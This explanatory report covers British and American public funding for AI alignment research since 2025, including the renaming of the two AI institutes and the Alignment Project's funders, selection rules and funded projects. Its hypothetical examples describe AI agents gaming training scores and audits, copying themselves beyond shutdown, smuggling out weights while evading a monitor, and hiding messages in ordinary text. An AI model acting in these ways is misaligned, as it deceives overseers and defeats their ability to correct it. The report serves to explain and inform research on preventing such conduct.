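# Public funding for AI alignment research in the United States and the United Kingdom since 2025

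## How the two AI institutes were renamed in 2025

AI alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to do what the people responsible for it intend, even when the system is too capable for them to check every action. Since 2025 the governments of the United Kingdom and the United States have started research programmes on alignment or related subjects. The British programme, the Alignment Project, belongs to the AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). The American programme, AI Forge, belongs to DARPA, the defence department's agency for high-risk research, and the National Science Foundation, which funds university research. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, works with both agencies.

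AISI and CAISI both date from November 2023, and each was originally called an "AI Safety Institute". In 2025 the minister in charge of each removed the word "safety" from its name. The name changes alone don't show whether the two governments gave up on the problem of AI systems that act against their makers' intentions. Judging that requires knowing what the terms mean and reading the announcements.

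### The vocabulary

If a company lets an AI agent (a system that takes actions as well as answering questions) pay its suppliers' invoices, an aligned agent pays what the company owes on time and asks a person when an invoice looks odd, even when nobody is checking. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science by over 100 experts (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), defines alignment more broadly, as a system's tendency to apply its abilities in ways that fit what people intend, what they value or the norms they hold. Those people may be the system's developers, its users, a particular community or society as a whole.

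In misalignment, by contrast, the system pursues aims or behaves in ways that its developers and users did not intend. For example, the developer might train the agent on a score for clearing invoices quickly, and the agent might learn to approve them without matching them to orders because that raises the score. It would do this without anyone attacking it or telling it to. Bengio and colleagues call this goal misspecification, where the training objective only approximates the developer's intended goal.

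Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down an AI system. For example, a company's accountants might withdraw an AI agent's password but be unable to stop its payments because it has copied itself to a server they cannot reach. There is no agreed threshold for how severe the situation must be. Bengio and colleagues reserve the term for systems that operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models, as reproduced in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), sets a lower threshold, requiring only that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Loss of control can also be passive, as when the company has let its bookkeepers go and cannot manage without the agent, even though the agent resists no one.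 *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) complains that much of the literature never defines control. A government can therefore promise work on "loss of control" without committing to anything very precise.

Interpretability is research that explains a model's behaviour by examining its internal workings. A researcher studying the invoice agent's model this way might find that its approvals depend on the logo at the top of the page and hardly at all on the amount.

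AI control covers measures meant to keep a system's actions within bounds even if the system is misaligned. For example, a bank can reject any payment over £500 that lacks a person's signature, and an AI agent making payments can't change that limit. This approach is attractive because it works even if no one finds out what the agent learned in training.

Adversarial robustness is a system's ability to keep working as intended when someone deliberately attacks it. For example, a fraudster might send an invoice with an instruction, hidden in white text on a white page, to pay a new bank account. A robust AI agent processing the invoice would ignore the instruction and pay the old account.

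The fraudster is a security risk because someone intends harm, and the defence is to stop that person or limit the attack. The agent that approves everything to raise its score is a misalignment risk, and catching fraudsters would not reduce it. Bengio and colleagues make the same distinction, listing cyberattacks and weapons under "malicious use" and loss of control under "malfunctions". The two kinds of risk can overlap. The previous edition, *International AI Safety Report* (2025), allowed for systems that undermine human control because a person designed or instructed them to.

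The 2026 glossary defines "safety" more broadly than "security". A safe system is unlikely to cause harm through misuse or malfunction, whereas a secure one withstands technical interference such as a cyberattack. By these definitions, a move from "safety" to "security" would leave out misalignment. But ministers usually use "security" to mean the security of the country and its people, and both a hacker and a system that no one can shut down could threaten that.

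### The founding in November 2023

The British institute grew out of an earlier government team, the Frontier AI Taskforce. According to *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update* (Donelan, 2023), a letter from the then technology secretary to a House of Lords committee, the Prime Minister announced the institute on 26 October 2023 and its functions and scope were published on 2 November. The November document, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (DSIT, 2023), gave the institute three functions: testing advanced AI systems, driving foundational safety research, and passing information between companies, governments and researchers. It also stated that the institute would not be a regulator.

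DSIT set four priorities for testing: capabilities useful to malicious actors, the effect of AI on society, the strength of the safeguards on existing systems, and loss of control. Effects on society included biased outputs, privacy harms and systemic discrimination. Loss of control covered abilities such as deceiving human operators, replicating autonomously and adapting to human attempts to intervene. DSIT explicitly put both safety and security in scope. It also wrote that the institute would "conduct and support" fundamental safety research in promising directions that others had neglected, so from the start its remit allowed it to pay outsiders to do alignment research.

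Its American counterpart had a narrower brief. On 1 November 2023 the Biden administration announced that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement and standards agency, would set up a US AI Safety Institute to carry out duties from an executive order that the President had signed the same week. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023), the new body would help develop standards for the safety, security and testing of models, write standards for authenticating AI-generated content, and provide places where researchers could test for emerging risks. The law firm Akin Gump's *Department of Commerce to Launch US Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023) added algorithmic discrimination and privacy to the list. The department did not list loss of control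 among these tasks or mention research grants, but it did promise cooperation with the British institute.

### The two announcements

Peter Kyle, the British technology secretary, renamed the UK institute at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025, days after an international AI summit in Paris. The UK government announced the change the same day in a press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*. Howard Lutnick, President Trump's commerce secretary, renamed the US institute on 3 June in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025). The table shows the two texts side by side.

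| | UK government, 14 February 2025 | U.S. Department of Commerce, 3 June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| New name | AI Security Institute | Center for AI Standards and Innovation |
| Risks | Chemical and biological weapons; cyber-attacks; crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse | Cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons; security flaws, backdoors and malign foreign influence in adversaries' AI systems |
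| Work dropped | Bias and freedom of speech | No project by name; Lutnick rejected "censorship and regulations". Content authentication and discrimination, both part of the 2023 plans, are absent |
| Duties added | A criminal misuse team with the Home Office; risk assessment with the defence ministry's science laboratory | Acting as industry's main contact in government; comparing American and adversary systems; opposing "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology |
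| Loss of control | Absent from the release, present in Kyle's speech that day | Absent |
| Misalignment | The word is absent from release and speech; the speech has the idea | Absent |

The British press release gives the impression that AISI is concerned with weapons, hacking and crime. But in *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, Kyle said the institute's scientists also wanted to understand how AI could undermine human control. He cited the 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* to say that risks might come from the models themselves as well as from people misusing them. He said that losing oversight and control of advanced AI would be "catastrophic". His everyday example of harm was still a security risk. Criminals had used live deepfakes on a video call to impersonate bank officials and had stolen $25 million.

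Ten days later, in *AI Security Institute*, a written statement to Parliament, Kyle (2025) repeated the passage about risks from the models themselves. He included it again in a letter of the same date to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee. In that letter, Kyle (2025) also explained that the work on bias had gone to other parts of his department, which were pursuing it through a scheme called the Fairness Innovation Challenge and through work on AI assurance. He had also instructed the institute to take a leading role in testing models from any country, open or closed.

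Kyle maintained throughout that the institute's work would not change, and in the statement to Parliament he described the new name as a better fit for priorities the team had always had. The founding document supports him on loss of control but not on bias, since DSIT listed biased outputs and discrimination among the testing priorities in 2023. The team may never have done much work on them, but fairness was dropped from the published remit.

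AISI's own publications are better evidence than a minister's speech because they show how its staff understood their job. In a blog post under its new name, the AI Security Institute described an approach to both misuse and loss of control and said it was conducting and funding technical research on them. It published its research agenda on 6 May 2025, and techUK (2025), the technology industry's trade body, identified alignment and control as one of the agenda's three main areas. *Our Research Agenda* lists a team for "autonomous systems" alongside the teams for cyber and criminal misuse. That team had built 50 tasks to test whether a model can copy itself across the internet. One task checks whether a model can smuggle out a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, while completing a legitimate job and avoiding detection by a second model.

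A day after the agenda appeared, the AI Security Institute's alignment team published a fuller account of its plans. The team treated systems that autonomously pursue a harmful course outside human control as a risk "to safety and security". Misalignment therefore remained part of the institute's work under the new name, classed as a security risk. The team also wrote that no known technical remedy is reliable for systems beyond artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that roughly matches people in all areas. It hoped to break the problem into pieces that existing fields, such as theoretical computer science, could work on. This plan more or less requires outside researchers and money to pay them.

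The American institute's new name contains "standards" and "innovation" but not "security", which appears in the British name. Security is still prominent in its mandate. CAISI is to measure and improve the security of AI systems, reach voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified tests of capabilities that may threaten national security. Lutnick's statement includes the word "safety" only as part of the institute's old name.

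Lutnick's tone was also nothing like Kyle's. He complained that officials had imposed censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators, but he also promised to keep AI systems secure to "our national security standards". Carvao (2025), in an opinion piece the next day, found this somewhat contradictory and read the change as a shift in emphasis from safety to secure innovation. Others thought less had changed. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, quoted Brad Carson, the president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, who welcomed the survival of the institute's "core mission under a new name". Carson has a point about testing, because the renamed institute kept the tasks of testing models and writing voluntary standards. But the tasks that the Commerce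 Department announced in 2023 had not included loss of control, so keeping the core mission did little for alignment.

Lutnick's statement directed CAISI to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", which is probably the phrase in it that matters most for alignment. His examples were cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The list was open-ended and did not rule out work on misalignment, but misalignment risks were hard to demonstrate in mid-2025, when most of the worry concerned systems more capable than any that existed. Kyle, by contrast, had granted that nobody yet knew the full extent of the risks from the models themselves, and gave that as a reason to study them. Lutnick came closest to the subject when he gave CAISI the duty to look for "other covert, malicious behavior" and for backdoors, which are a security risk because people plant them. He limited that duty to the systems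 of foreign adversaries.

The omission did not last, and by autumn 2026 the centre had helped write voluntary guidance for AI developers on incidents during training and testing. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* described the target as agents that act without instruction in ways that undermine their operators' rules and safeguards, which is misalignment, though not called that. By then the centre also had a third name. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) explains an executive order of 29 September 2026 that directs federal agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". In October, FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* already used the name Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The centre was still called CAISI for nearly the whole period since June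 2025.

In July 2025, five months after Kyle's speech, AISI opened the Alignment Project. It had lost the word "safety" from its name only months earlier. *Research Areas in AI Control (The Alignment Project by UK AISI)* (Stastny, Korbak and colleagues, 2025) describes the project as a global fund of over £15 million backed by governments, industry and philanthropy. The White House recommended federal research on interpretability, control and robustness in the same month, but the programme that took up those subjects did not come until June 2026. DARPA and the National Science Foundation run it, with CAISI as a partner.

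## The Alignment Project: its funders, rules and selection

The Alignment Project, AISI's grant fund for outside researchers, had over £15 million when it opened on 30 July 2025. The total had reached £27 million by 20 February 2026, when AISI announced the fund's first 60 awards.

### Who pays

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) launched the Alignment Project with nine partners, which the UK government listed in *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Six more joined in February 2026. AISI reported £12 million in new funding, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, in *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*.

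| Funder | Joined | Published contribution |
|---|---|---|
| AISI | July 2025 | No figure |
| UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main British public funder of research | July 2025 | No figure |
| Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British state agency for high-risk research | July 2025 | No figure |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute, through the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) | July 2025 | 1 million Canadian dollars |
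| Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud computing business | July 2025 | Up to £5 million in computing credits |
| Anthropic, the AI developer | July 2025 | No figure |
| Schmidt Sciences, Halcyon Futures, Safe AI Fund | July 2025 | No figures |
| OpenAI | February 2026 | $7.5 million, about £5.6 million |
| Microsoft | February 2026 | No figure |
| Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' AI Safety Institute | February 2026 | No figure |
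| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, Sympatico Ventures, Renaissance Philanthropy | February 2026 | No figures |

OpenAI's money comes through Renaissance Philanthropy, a non-profit that helps administer the grant. Microsoft and the other new members must have supplied the remaining £6.4 million of the new money, perhaps with additional contributions from existing members.

The Government of Canada (2025) announced its contribution to the Alignment Project at the launch. Anyone can apply to the fund, but CIFAR committed Canada's $1 million to four Canadian projects, as Brooks (2026) reported in *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*. Each project can receive up to $165,000 a year, so the money would last about eighteen months if all four drew the maximum.

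The British government has not published its own share of the £27 million. When an applicant asked which organisation was ultimately paying, the UK AI Security Institute replied in *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) that a coalition funded the programme under the lead of AISI, which DSIT funds. The government's share can be at most about £21 million, the amount left after OpenAI's £5.6 million and Canada's C$1 million (a little over £0.5 million). If the total includes Amazon's credits, the maximum falls to about £16 million. The true figure could be well below either, since AISI, UKRI and ARIA are only three of the thirteen other members, so the £27 million should not be read as British public spending on alignment.

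### Cash, computing credits and venture capital

Researchers can get three kinds of support, only one of which is an ordinary grant. Universities and non-profits receive cash, normally between £50,000 and £1 million per project, though the funders may consider larger sums. The recipients give up no ownership in return.

Computing credits let a team train and test models on a cloud provider's machines without paying, which helps because experiments on large models cost more than most university departments can afford. Amazon offered up to £5 million of credits at the launch, and Transformer reported in *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* that Anthropic would also provide computing resources. Credits differ from grants of the same face value because researchers can't use them to pay salaries, and they cost the provider less than that value when the machines would otherwise stand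 idle.

Companies may instead receive venture capital, where an investor buys a stake in the business and hopes to profit from it. The UK AI Security Institute told applicants at a webinar in August 2025 that this would follow "a standard venture capital model", and promised details of the timing later. Such an investor might back a start-up selling a tool for monitoring AI agents, but would not back a mathematician trying to prove a theorem about oversight, who has nothing to sell.

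AISI has not explained how it adds these up. It told applicants that the fund had "a total of £15 million funds available for distribution to awarded research proposals", which sounds like cash, but did not say whether this included Amazon's credits.

### One application from start to finish

The Alignment Project is open to applicants of any nationality from academic institutions, non-profits and companies. For example, an economist at a Dutch university could apply for £300,000 to study how incentives change an AI agent's behaviour. The UK government's official grant listing, *The Alignment Project*, defines an academic institution as one that can receive money from its own country's research funding agency. For the European Union, the test is eligibility for European Research Council grants. Non-profits must be registered as such in their own country, and companies are subject to additional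 terms that depend on the funder.

The economist must have an employment contract with the university for the length of the grant. A doctoral student without one could join the team but not lead it. AISI offered to pair independent researchers with an organisation that could hold the money for them. Before going further, officials check the university's legal registration and finances and look for signs of fraud. British subsidy law may also rule out bodies that sell goods or services on a market if they have received more than £315,000 in a certain class of small public grants over three financial years, though this would rarely affect a university.

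Applicants submit an expression of interest, a short application, through DSIT's online portal. The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* allows 500 words on the problem and the proposed solution, 500 on deliverables and timing, and 200 on the budget. Applicants also list up to five relevant pieces of earlier work and choose one of the fund's priority research areas. They had six weeks to apply, from 30 July to 10 September 2025. The short form suits people new to the subject, whom the institute particularly wanted, but it warned career-changers that approval was less likely without evidence of successful research.

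AISI researchers, known as research sponsors, then judge the application on five criteria, and it must pass all of them:

- Relevance: the project addresses the fund's subject, which is reducing the safety and security risks of misaligned AI systems.
- Feasibility: the method, timetable and budget are realistic.
- Innovation: the work does more than add a small improvement to existing research.
- Actionability: the project will produce something that developers, policymakers or other researchers can use.
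- Capacity: the team has the skills and resources to deliver.

Theorists may find actionability the hardest criterion to meet, because a proof can take years to become useful. AISI told applicants that it had no preference between theoretical and empirical work, or between immediate and long-term benefits. It also accepted non-technical proposals that met the criteria.

The UK AI Security Institute's *How to apply* gave 17 September as the date for results, one week after the deadline. The institute probably set that date before it knew how many people would apply. Over 800 did, so to meet that date the sponsors would have had to judge more than a hundred applications a day. Unsuccessful applicants got no individual feedback.

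If the economist makes the shortlist, AISI assigns the project a research sponsor, who works with the economist on the full proposal for three or four weeks. The sponsor might suggest a sharper research question, point out a risk in the method or ask why the budget needs two postdoctoral researchers. The economist then submits the proposal with an itemised budget and confirms that nothing affecting eligibility has changed. The deadline in the first round was 15 October.

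The sponsor has no vote on the result. A separate panel of expert reviewers assesses the full proposal and makes a recommendation, and a board decides. AISI calls this board a "selection board" in its advice to applicants and a "moderation board" in its account of the awards, presumably meaning the same body. The separation is sensible, since a sponsor who has spent a month improving a proposal will want it to succeed. But the sponsors also decide who reaches the shortlist, which is the stage where most applicants fail.

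AISI planned to give applicants its decisions between 5 and 19 November 2025. It announced the awards three months later, though it may have told the winners earlier. A shortage of money probably explains part of the delay. Geoffrey Irving, then AISI's chief scientist, posted on social media that his team had reviewed over 800 applications and found about 100 "very promising". He put the funding gap at £13 million to £17 million and appealed for new donors. The coalition then raised £12 million.

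### Terms of a grant

A successful applicant's university signs the funding agreement and receives the money. If the applicant moves to another university during the project, the agreement ends. AISI does not negotiate its standard terms, but other members of the coalition may set their own.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) explains in *The Alignment Project Cost Guidance* that the grant covers all eligible costs, including salaries, software, computing, travel and a contribution to overheads. The university can claim a flat 20% of labour costs for overheads or submit its own calculation. It can't claim for lobbying, staff training, long-term capital spending or contingencies. The fund reimburses the university monthly in arrears against agreed milestones, though AISI may make one payment in advance in exceptional cases. The research sponsor typically holds a monthly call with the team,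 and the team writes a final report.

The length of the grant may cause more trouble. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) recommended four to six months for projects it funds directly, compared with six to 24 months across the Alignment Project as a whole. Six months is very little time for basic research. Applicants pointed out that hiring a postdoctoral researcher could take up much of that time, and AISI replied that applicants could include recruitment in the timetable. Our economist's project would fit better with one of the other funders.

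The university keeps the intellectual property, but the Alignment Project receives a free worldwide licence to use it and to let others use it. AISI decides restrictions on publication case by case, depending on who funds the work, so researchers have no guarantee that they may publish whatever they find.

### The odds and the average grant

AISI received its 800-odd applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. It shortlisted 101 and funded 60, in eight countries.

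About 12.6% of applicants reached the shortlist, and 59% of those won a grant, for an overall success rate of about 7.5%. The exact shortlist and overall rates are slightly lower because AISI gives the number of applications only as "800+". Irving's count of about 100 promising proposals closely matches the shortlist, which suggests that many of the 41 unsuccessful shortlisted proposals were rejected for lack of money, though the panel may have found real faults in others.

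Official accounts differ on whether the whole £27 million went to the 60 projects. If it did, the average grant would be about £450,000. In February 2026, the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* described over £27 million as "now available", and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) also described it as available that day. AISI later wrote on the fund's website, *The Alignment Project*, that over £27 million "were awarded" to over 60 projects in the first round.

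Ministers have used a third wording, "up to". In *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to a parliamentary question, Kanishka Narayan (2026) described a consortium "distributing up to £27m". An earlier ministerial answer, in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence*, had likewise put the original fund at "up to £15m". "Over £27 million awarded" means that at least that much has already gone out, whereas "up to £27m" is a limit the consortium may never reach.

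Irving's appeal allows a rough check. If the original £15 million plus a gap of £13 million to £17 million would have paid for about 100 projects, the average project would have cost £280,000 to £320,000. The table shows how much the average changes with the assumption.

| Assumption | Total for 60 projects | Average |
|---|---|---|
| The projects received the full £27 million in grants | £27 million | £450,000 |
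| The £27 million includes £5 million of Amazon credits, and the rest was cash for the projects | £22 million | About £367,000 in cash |
| The projects cost what Irving's figures imply | £17 million to £19 million | £280,000 to £320,000 |

The estimate from Irving's figures is rough, because the winning projects may have been larger than the typical shortlisted one and sponsors may have revised budgets upwards. Still, it is a good reason to treat the £450,000 figure as an upper estimate unless AISI confirms that the full sum went out as grants.

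### Should AI companies help to pay?

Four of the funders, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, sell AI systems or the computing that runs them, and the fund exists to study how such systems might go wrong. An AI company that helps pay for this research could favour projects that make its products look safe or that it can turn into features. It might also steer money away from work that would support stricter regulation. Capacity's *OpenAI and Microsoft boost UK AI Alignment Project* (2026) raised a related worry in its headline about "digital sovereignty", a country's ability to run its technology without depending on foreign firms.

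OpenAI's £5.6 million is about a fifth of the £27 million total and nearly half of the money that arrived in February. It would pay for twelve projects at £450,000 each. If the total also includes Amazon's full £5 million of credits, the two companies account for almost 40% of it.

OpenAI answered the objection in its grant announcement, *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*. It wrote that its funding did not create a new selection process "nor influence the existing process", but would let the fund support more projects that reviewers had already vetted. OpenAI also said it wanted outside research because independent teams can test ideas that don't fit any one company's plans.

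The timing supports OpenAI's position on this round. Business Today dates the pledge to 19 February 2026, one day before AISI announced the awards and five months after applications closed. By then AISI had set the research priorities and criteria, and applicants had written their proposals. OpenAI may have been in talks with AISI for some time before the pledge, but it's hard to see how it could have shaped the pool of applicants.

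The published rules are less reassuring. Reviewers must consider conflicts of interest from the expression of interest onwards, and the panel is independent of the sponsors. But the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) told applicants that each funder "may review and score applications according to their own criteria", and each may attach its own terms. A company could therefore decline to fund a project it disliked without breaking any rule. OpenAI has promised not to influence selection, but its promise does not bind Amazon, Anthropic or Microsoft. AISI could largely settle whether funders influenced selection by publishing which funder paid for which project and whether any funder had used its own scoring.

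A board of seven outside experts guides the fund's "direction and research focus", according to the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). One member, Zico Kolter, also sits on OpenAI's board, and another, Sydney Levine, works at Google DeepMind. A third, Yoshua Bengio, founded LawZero, a non-profit that won one of the 60 grants. Under the rules, the panel and the selection board make individual decisions, and the advisers have no part in them. In a field this small, a fund that excluded everyone with such ties would struggle to find good advisers. But the process would be easier to trust if AISI named the people who chose the projects and recorded who had recused themselves.

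There are also good reasons to take the companies' money. Companies that create a risk should pay some of the cost of reducing it, and without their contributions AISI would have had to reject more proposals that it judged promising. The greater danger is probably that AISI will come to depend on them over time. If it has to ask the same few companies for money before each round, it has a reason not to annoy them, even if they never ask for anything in return.

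### The second round

AISI announced in February 2026 that applications for another round would open "this summer", and the government promised the same in its press release. For a while, the UK AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas*, on the fund's website, also carried a notice that applications were expected to reopen in summer 2026.

By mid-August, the promised round had not opened, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had published no budget, dates or rules for it. In a change from its earlier plan, AISI wrote on the fund's homepage that applications were closed and that it was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026". It expected to run other academic grant programmes and directed researchers to its general grants page.

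AISI gave no reason for the change. The first round may have used up all the money, as the word "awarded" on the same homepage implies, and a new round would then have needed a new appeal to donors. The fund had also lost Irving, its most visible advocate, at some point, since 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast on AI, introduced him in an interview as cofounder and chief scientist of Resolution, a new body working on the alignment of superintelligence. His departure may have had nothing to do with the decision.

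On 24 October 2026 the government announced an extra £120 million for AISI itself, ahead of the budget. *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, an agency report in The Straits Times, describes AISI's work as testing powerful models before release and does not mention a new round of the Alignment Project. Some of the money may still reach outside researchers through the other grant programmes that AISI expects to run.

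## What the Alignment Project pays for

The Alignment Project funds research on two questions, which the UK AI Security Institute set out in its guidance for applicants. The first is how to prevent AI systems from carrying out actions that endanger collective security, even when they attempt to. The second is how to design systems that don't attempt such actions. *The Alignment Project by UK AISI*, an introduction to the fund on the forum LessWrong, calls the first "AI control" and the second "AI alignment".

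A bank's limit on an AI agent's payments is an example of control. Designing an agent that never tries to pay a fraudulent invoice is much harder, and nobody knows how to do it reliably. But controls may fail once a system is capable enough to get around them, so it makes sense for the fund to pay for research on both.

### The research agenda

The UK AI Security Institute divided its agenda by academic discipline, so a cryptographer can go straight to the questions about cryptography. The disciplines are ordered roughly from the most theoretical to the most empirical. The institute also accepts projects outside the listed problems if they address either of the two main questions.

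Research Connect's *AI Security Institute Opens £15 Million Funding Programme to Tackle Risks*, a notice for potential applicants, picked out four of the priority areas: information theory and cryptography, computational complexity, cognitive science, and benchmark design. The agenda also covers game theory, learning theory and AI control. Each field has something different to offer:

- Information theory and cryptography: cryptographers design systems on the assumption that someone capable will try to cheat, which is a sensible assumption about a misaligned AI system.
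- Computational complexity theory: this field studies when a weak checker can verify the work of a much stronger problem-solver, as people will have to do with very capable AI.
- Economics and game theory: these offer ways to set rules and incentives for systems whose goals may differ from their owners' goals.
- Learning theory: this could explain which behaviour a training process will produce, and whether the behaviour will carry over to new situations.
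- Cognitive science: developers train models on people's judgements, so they need to know where those judgements go wrong.
- Benchmark design and evaluation: better tests would show whether a method really reduces misalignment or only appears to.
- AI control: researchers build monitors and restrictions that should hold even against a system that is working against them.

Some fields get far more detail than others. AISI attributes this mostly to what its staff and collaborators had worked on, and tells applicants not to read it as a ranking. Many of the alignment questions concern scalable oversight and debate, according to the Alignment Forum post *The Alignment Project by UK AISI*.

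Scalable oversight means supervising an AI system on work that its supervisors can't check directly. Debate is one way to attempt it. Suppose an AI agent reports that a company's million invoices add up to £50 million, and nobody has time to add them up. A second AI system, the challenger, disputes the total. The agent must then give a total for each half of the invoices, and the challenger picks the half it considers wrong. They repeat this with the chosen half, and after about 20 rounds only one invoice is left, which an accountant can check. If the original total was wrong, at least one of the two smaller totals must be wrong in every round, so an honest challenger can always win.

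The accountant needs to look at only one invoice to check a million. Most important questions, such as whether a large piece of software is safe to install, can't be broken down so easily. Complexity theorists can help establish which questions can be, and whether a dishonest debater could exploit the rest.

### Scientist AI

LawZero, Yoshua Bengio's non-profit, won its grant for a design it calls Scientist AI. Language models learn from text written by people, who lie, flatter and protect their own interests, and a model can pick up these habits. If developers then train it to act on its own, it may use them to pursue a goal that nobody gave it. The safety report by Bengio and colleagues cites a 2025 paper, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, on whether Scientist AI could offer a safer path.

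When it announced the awards, the UK AI Security Institute said that LawZero is building a "contextualization" system that tracks where web data came from and how far to trust it. With that context, a model should learn from a supplier's website only that the supplier claims never to overcharge, whereas it might otherwise learn the claim as fact.

LawZero is also building two components, one that proposes hypotheses and one that checks them. They communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the exchange. For example, if a company's electricity bill doubles, the proposer might suggest that the supplier raised its prices. The checker might compare the old and new tariffs and report that the price rise accounts for only a tenth of the increase.

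LawZero trains the checker to minimise agency, meaning its tendency to choose answers for their effect on the world. A checker without goals would have no reason to deceive anyone or to accept weak explanations, as it would if it had a goal such as getting bills paid quickly.

AISI hasn't published a success criterion for the project, but a reasonable one would be that the checker still rejects false hypotheses after researchers have trained the proposer to get them accepted. The checker's verdict should also stay the same when researchers change what they tell it about the consequences, for example by saying that LawZero will replace it if it rejects the hypothesis.

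I would expect the readable exchange to be the weakest part of the design.

A model's written reasoning doesn't always match how it reached its answer, and two components that train together could develop a private code inside ordinary sentences. A checker that only gives verdicts also has a commercial problem, because companies buy agents to carry out tasks. They could still use it to screen an agent's proposed actions, which would make Scientist AI a form of AI control as well.

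### Mechanism and information design

The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are working with colleagues to apply mechanism design and information design to AI systems whose goals may differ from those of the people who run them. Mechanism design is the study of how to choose rules so that people who pursue their own interests still produce the result the rule-maker wants. Information design is the study of what each of those people should be allowed to know.

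They deal with incentive problems like the one in this invented example. A company gives its invoice agent one point for every invoice it pays and nothing for one it refers to a person. The agent can detect faulty invoices, but the company can't without an audit. The agent therefore scores best by paying every invoice, including the faulty ones.

The company now audits a random share *p* of the paid invoices and deducts 20 points for each faulty one it finds. Paying a faulty invoice is then worth 1 − 20*p* points on average. If the company audits 5% of paid invoices, the average is zero, the same as for a referral. At 6% it is −0.2, so the agent does better by referring every faulty invoice.

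This only works if the agent can't tell which invoices the company will audit. If it can, it will refer the faulty ones among that 6% and pay the faulty ones among the other 94%. An agent that remembers past audits might notice that they always happen on Mondays. The company can prevent this by erasing the agent's memory after each job, which it couldn't do with a human bookkeeper. But the agent would then also forget which suppliers overcharged last year. The economists call the choice of what a system remembers "memory design", and it is one of the project's two main topics.

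They also study how an AI system's behaviour adapts to its users' preferences over time. For example, an agent might learn that its manager dislikes being interrupted and so refer fewer invoices to the manager, who would be happier even though the accounts would be worse.

The example assumes that the company knows the agent's goals, but in alignment that knowledge is hard to get. Training might instead have produced an agent that behaves as if each payment were worth 30 points. That agent would come out 10 points ahead by paying a faulty invoice even if the company audited every one, so no amount of auditing would deter it. The project would succeed if it found rules that work without exact knowledge of a system's goals, and if experiments showed that real models respond to those rules as the theory predicts.

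### Energy Conserving Descent

Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford are working on optimisers, the procedures that adjust a model's weights during training. Two sets of weights can do equally well in training but behave differently afterwards. For example, an invoice agent could get a perfect score by matching every invoice to an order. If the training data contained no fraud by familiar suppliers, it could score just as well by approving everything those suppliers send. Developers can't reliably predict which of these solutions training will produce.

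Training is a search for weights with a low "loss", a measure of the model's errors. If loss is pictured as height in a landscape, most optimisers work roughly like a ball rolling downhill with friction, which stops in whatever hollow it reaches. Energy Conserving Descent (ECD), which Silverstein developed with G. Bruno De Luca, is more like a ball without friction. Its energy stays constant, so it doesn't stop in the first hollow. If the motion is chaotic enough, physicists can calculate how likely the ball is to be in each part of the landscape. The developer then knows how likely different training results are, but still can't predict the result of a single run.

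Suppose the probability that training ends in a region is proportional to the region's size divided by its loss, which is a much simpler formula than the real one. Two regions of equal size with losses of 0.1 and 0.2 would have probabilities of 67% and 33%. If the higher-loss region were three times as large as the other, it would become the more likely result, at 60%. A developer who knew these probabilities in advance could change the training to shift them.

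The Stanford team plans to test ECD on models of a meaningful size. It will check whether a change to the attention blocks, the parts of a model that determine which earlier words affect the next one, speeds up training and improves results. It will also try to steer training towards complex, aligned solutions and away from simpler, misaligned ones.

Success is easier to define for this project than for the other two. Over many training runs, the share of each kind of solution should match the predicted odds, and the researchers should be able to raise the share of aligned ones. ECD would also have to need about as much compute as existing optimisers, or developers would have little reason to switch.

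Even then, someone would have to work out which solutions are aligned. Matching invoices to orders could have exactly the same loss as trusting familiar suppliers, and ECD would then favour whichever solution took up more of the loss landscape, which might not be the aligned one.

### Awards by subject and country

The 60 projects come from eight countries, according to the UK government. Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees* describes two awards at Stanford, one to study how training can produce a dangerously misaligned system and the other to study the data that agents need in order to reflect people's honest preferences. The ELLIS Institute (2026) in Tübingen won a grant to study whether models can detect when someone is testing them. Amii (2026), a machine learning institute in Alberta, Canada, announced two projects on making advanced AI more trustworthy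 and secure.

The table sorts these eight awards by the country of the recipient's institution and by the field whose experts could best review the main result. ECD therefore counts as machine learning, although its central idea comes from physics.

| Project | Recipients | Country | Field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientist AI | LawZero | Canada | Machine learning |
| Mechanism and information design | Bergemann (Yale), Morris (MIT) and colleagues | United States | Economic theory |
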